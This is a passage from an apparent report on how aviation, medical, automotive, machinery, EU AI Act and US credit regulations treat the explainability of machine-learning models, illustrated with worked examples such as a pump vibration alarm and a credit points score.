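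- **Timeliness:** it arrives when the operator can use it.
- **Validity:** it is correct for the output it explains.

EASA suggests that a relevant explanation could include the system's goal, its usual reasoning, the conditions it considered and the sources of its data. Data sources matter because two pilots who get weather information from different sources, for example, may disagree without realising why.

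The right amount of detail depends on the operator's experience and the time available. A new pilot may want to know why the hydraulic alarm has sounded, while a pilot dealing with an engine failure may have time to read only "vibration 12.3, limit 11". EASA warns that a long explanation can overload people in an emergency and a very short one can leave them confused.

The timing of an explanation also depends on the effect of the action. If a system can lower the landing gear, it should tell the crew before doing so, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In other emergencies, an explanation may be useful only afterwards.

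EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what operators learn about a system in training and later use to interpret its behaviour. Latent explainability suits small models particularly well. A pilot who has learned that the alarm always sounds above 11 mm/s can predict many of the model's outputs without any message on the display. The pilot can also notice that something is wrong if vibration reaches 13 mm/s and no alarm sounds.

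EASA treats trust as only one purpose of an explanation. A message that the system has malfunctioned should reduce the pilot's trust in it. But it is hard to ensure that operators respond this way, as Jabbour and colleagues found with clinicians and a biased model.

Of the five attributes, EASA gives validity the least attention. It expects the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid but, unlike for most of the other attributes, doesn't suggest how to show this. The applicant could prove that the hydraulic alarm's stated limit of 11 matches the network, but there is no obvious equivalent for a saliency map.

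### From guidance towards rules

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the EU AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal keeps explainability as a key element, still classifies systems by their authority, and adds safety impact as a criterion. The proposal may also broaden what counts as explainability. EASA's slides on it show part of an ethics objective about interaction with AI moving to the explainability objectives, and over-reliance moving to human factors.

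EASA's first proposal on AI is a general framework, and a second will connect it to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says the second is planned for 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments on the first closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by its AI conference in September.

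EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). Explanations for developers and investigators are more important for level 3 systems, because there may be no operator present to notice a mistake. People may be able to read the rules of symbolic models directly.

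In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It also suggests questions that authorities could ask companies. The questions about assurance cover data, performance, generalisation and robustness. Explanations appear only in a question about the human role, alongside alerts, overrides and training. An authority that relied only on this list could easily treat explanation as a matter of cockpit design and never ask whether anyone had explained the model itself.

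### The joint industry standard

Developers also need an agreed method for producing the evidence. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are jointly preparing one, called ARP6983 and ED-324. They presented a draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in August 2025.

In the slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the problem is that people can't directly understand the design of a learned model or trace its details to a requirement. The draft deals with this mainly through control of the development process and measured performance. Developers must:

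- assess the hazards of the whole system before they apply the standard
- set requirements for performance, data quality and the development process
- define the boundary of the learned part, including the processing of its data
- produce more evidence where a failure would be more serious.

The first edition covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. It allows them up to level C on aircraft, the same limit as EASA's. For air traffic management, which uses separate scales, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's initial limit, so a developer could follow the standard and still have a system that EASA would not accept.

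The first edition also leaves out human factors, so developers can't rely on it for explanations aimed at pilots. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", a much narrower view than EASA's. Under this view, an alarm that stays within its allowed miss rate could count as safe even if nobody knew which overloads it misses.

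The standard, ED-324, appears to be late. SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's undated working-group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, along with a separate report on human factors that has the same target.

FAA research on "overarching properties" offers a more general way to organise the evidence. Developers would have to show that they have defined the right behaviour (intent), that the system behaves as defined (correctness) and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Innocuity is close to EASA's "absence of unintended behaviours". None of the three properties requires an explanation, but for a small network an explanation could help developers find the extra behaviour they need to check.

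### The traffic-detection case

Cima and colleagues applied EASA's ideas to a neural network for detecting other aircraft in camera images. The project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and followed an earlier one on visual landing guidance. Daedalean supplied the system, and EASA chose it partly because it was complex enough to represent future products.

Besides the network's accuracy, Cima and colleagues examined how to preserve its performance on the aircraft's hardware, detect images unlike the training data, estimate uncertainty and combine the network with conventional software that tracks aircraft over time. They also analysed the hazards to which the network could contribute. Even a perfect explanation of the network's output for one image would not answer most of these questions.

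The project's work on explainability aimed to survey existing methods and find out which gaps in learning assurance, "if any", they could fill. It found that the methods could contribute both to learning assurance and to the interaction between people and the system. But the project was a study of possible methods, and its report explicitly creates no expectations about future certification.

A similar system may since have come close to approval. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said an AI-based traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. EASA's conference paper from September 2026 lists the agency's recent work on AI but doesn't mention such a certification. It describes assistance for aircrew as "already being explored".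 The system may have been certified anyway, but the paper gives no reason to assume it was.

Under EASA's guidance, explanations alone can't be sufficient to certify a system, because the applicant also needs learning assurance. To judge how much the explanations contributed to a certification, an assessor would have to know which claims they supported and whether anyone had tested their fidelity.

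## What other regulators ask for

An aircraft maker has to explain a learned model to pilots as well as to engineers and assessors. Regulators in other fields tend to focus on one audience. Medical regulators mainly want clinicians to have the information they need to use a device. Vehicle and machinery standards require evidence that engineers can use to find and control hazards. Credit scoring is not physically dangerous, but rejected loan applicants have a right to know why they were turned down.

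### Medical devices

In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), its Canadian counterpart and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* summarises the principles as covering who needs information and why, what to tell them, and where, when and how to tell them. The principles include a model's logic in what should be communicated, but only when it is available, so a company can follow them with a model that nobody can explain.

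The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software has a similar emphasis. It recommends that companies applying for approval describe the model, the data behind it, its performance in different groups of patients and their plans for monitoring it. It doesn't require a readable model or a particular explanation method. FDA guidance isn't binding, and it's worth checking whether a final version has replaced the draft before preparing an application.

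According to MHRA's report, BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a British and American standard on risk management, defines explainability as a system's ability to present the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand. Where possible, the explanation should include how much weight each input has. If a model is too opaque for a full explanation, the developer should justify this and reduce the resulting risks in other ways.

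This gives a simple model a modest advantage. In a points score, the weights are the model, so the developer has nothing to justify. The developer of a network could offer a SHAP chart that looks much like a list of weights. But the "and" and "or" alarms had identical Shapley values and behaved differently when one input changed, so the chart could meet the wording of the standard without letting anyone predict what the device will do.

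The MHRA's report comes from a workshop in March 2025 and isn't formal policy. Clinicians, companies, academics and regulators discussed OncoFlow, a tool that extracts facts from a cancer patient's records and matches them with possible treatments. It uses large language models, which are far too large for a person to read. Its developers explained it with a written statement, a step-by-step account of each recommendation, and charts.

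Participants agreed that regulators need global explanations and clinicians need local ones. Most patients want to know how a decision about their health was made, without the technical detail. Participants also warned that too much information can make users less confident and too little can lead them to trust the device blindly.

Participants were unsure how to tell whether an explanation is correct. They noted that SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining, and suggested comparing several methods, since agreement might indicate reliability. Agreement is weak evidence, though, because SHAP and integrated gradients agreed on those two alarms but did not distinguish between them. Participants also suggested checking whether clinicians find an explanation plausible, but the misleading explanation that persuaded the law students would have passed that check.

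MHRA also lists lessons from its earlier work, including that the idea that interpretability must reduce accuracy is a "myth", and that simpler models may be just as effective and safer. This is close to Rudin's position, but the report doesn't propose faster approval for simple models.

The UK is now planning wider changes. In September 2026, an expert group set up by MHRA published its recommendations in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). HTN's summary, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, reports that the recommendations include user-centred design, transparency for the people who use devices, and more regular performance reports. It mentions no separate requirement for explainability. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) suggests that regulators may increasingly expect manufacturers to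 provide model cards, which summarise how developers built and tested a model.

MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) confirms that the government has accepted the Commission's recommendations. Acceptance doesn't change the law immediately, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

The Commission also wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out who controls which risks, so that front-line staff don't carry all the responsibility. Without such a contract, a manufacturer could give a nurse a list of important factors and then blame the nurse for not spotting the model's mistake. Patient Safety Learning reports that respondents to a consultation disagreed about who should be liable when an AI system contributes to harm. Some chose the clinician, and others chose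 the healthcare provider or the manufacturer.

### Road vehicles

Three international standards cover different sources of danger in a car. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI and treats explainability as a property that affects safety.

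ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to analyse how road conditions can lead to an error in the model and then to a hazard. For example, when the sun is low, the camera's image loses contrast, the network misses a pedestrian, and the car doesn't brake. This explanation is for engineers and assessors, and the driver may never see it.

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines which explanation methods could supply this kind of evidence. It derives 19 criteria from the three standards and AMLAS, spread over seven stages from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. The standards describe the results engineers need but leave the choice of method open, so the researchers had to interpret them.

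They then scored six types of explanation on every criterion. A method got two points if it produced the kind of output the criterion required, one if it partly did, and none if it never could. For example, one criterion is a directed path from a road condition to dangerous behaviour. SHAP got no points because it produces a ranked list, which can't show a directed path however accurate it is. A structural causal model got two because it is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, with an equation for each effect.

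For each stage, the researchers compared the best causal method with the best of the others:

gap = (best causal score − best other score) / (2 × number of criteria).

They called causal methods necessary if the gap was at least 30%. The table shows four of the stages.

| Stage | Example of the evidence needed | Best causal score | Best other score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | A path from cause to hazard | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 62.5% |
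| Managing data | Conditions that the data lacks | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Monitoring in service | A warning of unusual behaviour | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0% |
| Investigating incidents | The root cause, not a symptom | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% |

Causal methods had no advantage in the other three stages, which are setting safety requirements, developing the model and verifying it. By this scoring, SHAP is acceptable for safety requirements and verification, so the study doesn't rule out attributions. It suggests, however, that a company can't use one popular method for the whole safety case.

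### What counts as causal

The result depends heavily on what "causal" means. Priyadershi and colleagues use the definition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes questions about association (what tends to occur together), intervention (what would happen if someone changed something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different).

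Association and intervention can give opposite answers. Suppose the pump has a cooling fan, which operators switch on for 90% of hot days and 5% of cool days. One day in five is hot. The chance that a seal bursts is:

| | Fan on | Fan off |
|---|---|---|
| Hot day | 6% | 10% |
| Cool day | 0.5% | 1% |

The fan halves the risk on cool days and reduces it on hot ones. But in the pump's records, seals burst on 5% of the days with the fan on and only 1.2% of the days with it off, because operators mostly use the fan when the pump is already in danger. To find the effect of switching the fan on every day, engineers have to weight hot and cool days by how often they occur:

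P(burst | do(fan on)) = 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.6%.

The "do" means someone sets the fan instead of observing it. With the fan always off, the risk is 2.8%. An engineer who treated the association as a causal effect would remove the fan and make the pump more dangerous.

This shows why a hazard analysis needs more than correlations, but not that the standards require a structural causal model. Safety engineers can also work out a chain of causes themselves, from tests and their knowledge of the system. An attribution could then be one piece of evidence for one link in that chain. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations of the standards would favour no particular method.

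Their view that SHAP can only answer questions about association is also debatable. Some versions of SHAP intervene on the model by replacing inputs with baseline values and running it again. But they don't intervene on anything on the road, and the output is still a list that doesn't show which variables affect which.

With a small model, engineers can change an input and see how the output changes. This shows the input's causal effect on the output without any explanation method. It doesn't show what makes pumps vibrate or seals burst, so engineers still need to investigate those physical causes.

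### A causal model with missing causes

The scoring covers only the form of an explanation. A structural causal model would get full marks even if its arrows were wrong. To see how much this matters, Priyadershi and colleagues tested three methods on a model that plans a car's path from camera images. They used 1,996 real driving clips and degraded them in seven ways, including fog, rain, blur and added brightness, at several levels of severity.

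The causal model the researchers fitted to the results linked only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the car's path. A looser statistical threshold added fog, but not rain, motion blur or a blocked sensor. Simply comparing the path in clean and degraded clips revealed an effect for all seven. The researchers also tried to identify the cause of a failure from its later effects alone. They were right 30.4% of the time, compared with the 30.8% they would have achieved by always guessing the most common cause.

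Among failures that the driving model's own written reasoning didn't reflect, SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five inputs 52.9% of the time. In one case, extra brightness shifted the car's path by 32 metres as it approached a stop signal, and SHAP ranked brightness eighth. However, the researchers had applied SHAP to a separate statistical model that explained only about 12% of the variation in the path changes, so even a perfect explanation of that model would have revealed little about the car.

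For a safety engineer, the plain comparison of clean and degraded clips was the most informative test, although it isn't one of the six explanation methods. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that a method with the wrong form of output may still help find possible causes, and may do so better than a poor causal model. They all work for NVIDIA, which supplied the data and the driving model. They did the scoring themselves and plan to have outside raters repeat it.

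### Machinery

The pump alarm would come under the standards for industrial machinery. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. For protection that rarely has to act, level 2 allows between 1 failure in 100 demands and 1 in 1,000, and level 3 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A limit of fewer than 1 missed overload in 1,000 is therefore at the least strict end of level 3, and that limit would have to cover the sensors and the cut-off switch as well as the model.

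To reach a level, engineers must achieve a low failure rate and also control systematic faults, which come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Wrong outputs from the pump's network are faults of this kind, so a second copy of the network would repeat them. Engineers can reduce this risk with a backup of a different design.

Experts generally interpret the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as advising against using AI in safety functions, even to diagnose faults. A common solution is to assign the safety function to a conventional monitor, such as the pump's reserve rule. The safety case then doesn't depend on an explanation of the network, as long as the monitor can control the hazard on its own. The reserve rule can't, because it can miss overloads when vibration is low and the temperature is moderate.

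In January 2024, the bodies that write these standards published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety systems. The report also divides AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
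- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can find other methods to show that it has the necessary properties.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is sufficient.

These classes could give a simple model an easier route to approval. The pump's tree is only a few lines of code, and engineers could review each line like any other program, so they could argue for Class I. They would still have to justify the thresholds, which came from data. The network seems closer to Class II, because a solver can prove some of its properties even though nobody can review its parameters one by one.

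TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them, so developers should check which parts have come into force. In the EU, a new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. It treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component, so the pump's alarm would count as one whether it was a decision tree or a neural network.

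### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. A system's use determines whether it is high-risk, so a simple model is not exempt just because it is readable. High-risk systems include many medical devices that use AI and systems that assess a person's creditworthiness.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, they must also describe features that help to explain its output.

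Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Showing them the important factors may not achieve this, since the clinicians in Jabbour's study had explanations and still followed a biased model.

Neither article requires anyone to know how the model works inside. If the pump's network were a high-risk system, the company could give operators its tested miss rate, a list of conditions in which it is unreliable and a stop button, without extracting a rule from the network. The Act comes closer to the inner workings in its rules on technical documentation, which is for the authorities and must describe the system's general logic and main design choices. The word "general" leaves developers a lot of freedom, and Mahale's experiment showed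 how easily different search settings can produce different accounts of the same network.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. For example, a bank might have to explain that a score led to a refusal and that missed payments were the main reason, but it wouldn't have to hand over the model. The right applies only if other EU law doesn't already provide it.

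EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions. Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to have an individual decision explained. France has a stricter rule for decisions by public bodies. Since 2016, citizens have been able to ask for the parameters that an algorithm applied to their case and, where appropriate, the weights of those parameters. An office that used a points score could send the person their completed score sheet, but one that used a neural network would have to decide what "weights" means, because a list of thousands of parameters would explain nothing to the person who asked.

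The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

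### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons for the decision. Telling applicants only that their score was too low isn't enough. Lenders usually give up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with the credit limits.

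The official interpretation of Regulation B says a lender can find the principal reasons from a score by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average. The lender can also use another method that gives similar results.

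Suppose an applicant needs 60 points and gets 41.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 8 | 20 | 12 | 22 | 14 |
| Length of credit history | 6 | 12 | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 17 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 12 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 62 | 21 | 78 | 37 |

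The main reason for the refusal is the applicant's card balances if the lender compares the applicant with people who just passed, but the short credit history if it compares the applicant with all applicants. Both answers are correct and both calculations are acceptable, so the lender's choice of baseline determines which reason the applicant reads first. For a points score, each factor's shortfall against the average of all applicants is its Shapley value with the sign reversed.

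The applicant couldn't predict from either reason what would change the decision. If they reduced their card balances enough to score 22 points, the total would be 55. If they waited until their credit history earned 24 points, it would be 59. The lender would refuse in both cases. A useful counterfactual would have to combine changes, such as 20 points for card balances and 13 for credit history, which gives exactly 60. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to provide such a counterfactual.

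The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an automated decision often want action more than an explanation. They suggested that outside auditors who test a system might protect people better. For example, an auditor could find out whether a lender using a credit score refuses too many people with short credit histories who would have repaid, which a single applicant could not learn from a refusal letter.

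### Why points scores persist

The duty to give reasons is probably one reason lenders still use points scores. A lender can find the reasons for a score by subtraction, and an auditor can repeat the calculation by hand. If the lender uses a network instead, it must choose an attribution method, and different methods may produce different reasons. A lender that gives a wrong reason could be breaking the law even if its decision to refuse was sound.

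The lender may also lose little accuracy by using a simple model, judging by the credit-scoring competition that Rudin describes. Under Regulation B, lenders don't need approval for each scoring model before using it, so choosing a simple one doesn't formally make approval easier.

Bank supervisors have a different interest in the model, since a bad one could lose a bank a lot of money. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk. They expected banks to have independent reviewers check that a model's design is sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. The guidance covered models of all types and didn't prescribe an explanation method. A points score makes the design easier to review, because a reviewer can ask why a factor has 20 points and not 10.

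Authorities can withdraw or replace the guidance on model risk, and any advice on how lenders should explain complex algorithms, much more easily than they can change regulations. A bank should check that such a document is current before relying on it. If authorities withdrew the advice on algorithms, lenders would still have to give specific reasons, because Regulation B requires them to.

### Using evidence for the wrong purpose

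The table compares what each field requires.

| Field | What developers or users must explain | To whom | Is a method prescribed? | Does a simple model help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Performance, limits and important factors | Mainly clinicians and regulators | No | Less to justify, but no faster approval |
| Road vehicles | How conditions can lead to hazards | Engineers and assessors | No | It makes the model's part of the chain easier to trace |
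| Machinery | Why the safety function is reliable | Engineers and assessors | Depends on the type of AI | Conventional review may be possible |
| EU AI Act | How to interpret and oversee the system, and the main elements of some decisions | Deployers, authorities and people affected | No | No exemption, but easier to explain |
| US credit | The principal reasons for a refusal | The applicant | Acceptable calculations for scores | The reasons are easy to calculate |

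A company that sells in several fields may not be able to reuse its evidence, because an explanation can be correct for one purpose and fail another. Suppose a hospital's sepsis score displays "antibiotics ordered" as the most important factor. The doctor correctly learns why the score went up, but an engineer would see evidence that the model is reacting to the doctor's own suspicion of sepsis. The display could therefore meet a requirement to show important factors and also be the strongest evidence against using the model.

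A formal proof has the opposite weakness. A bank could prove that a higher income never lowers anyone's score, whatever their other circumstances. An assessor could use this as a region claim about the model, but an applicant who has been turned down would learn nothing from it about their own case.

A reason that is good enough for a credit applicant can be dangerous in engineering. A lender that gives card balances as the main reason for refusing credit isn't claiming that lower balances would reverse the decision. But if an engineer gives vibration as the main reason the pump tripped, a colleague may well assume that the alarm would trip again at the same vibration. The "and" alarm, which needs both high vibration and high temperature, wouldn't trip again if its thermometer had failed in the meantime.

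Developers can derive most of these explanations from the model itself if it is readable. They can use the pump's tree to produce a message for the operator, a map of every dangerous reading for the assessor and an exact reconstruction for an accident investigator. These will agree unless someone makes a mistake. If developers used the network instead, they might need an attribution, a solver and a causal model, and they would have to check each result against the network separately.
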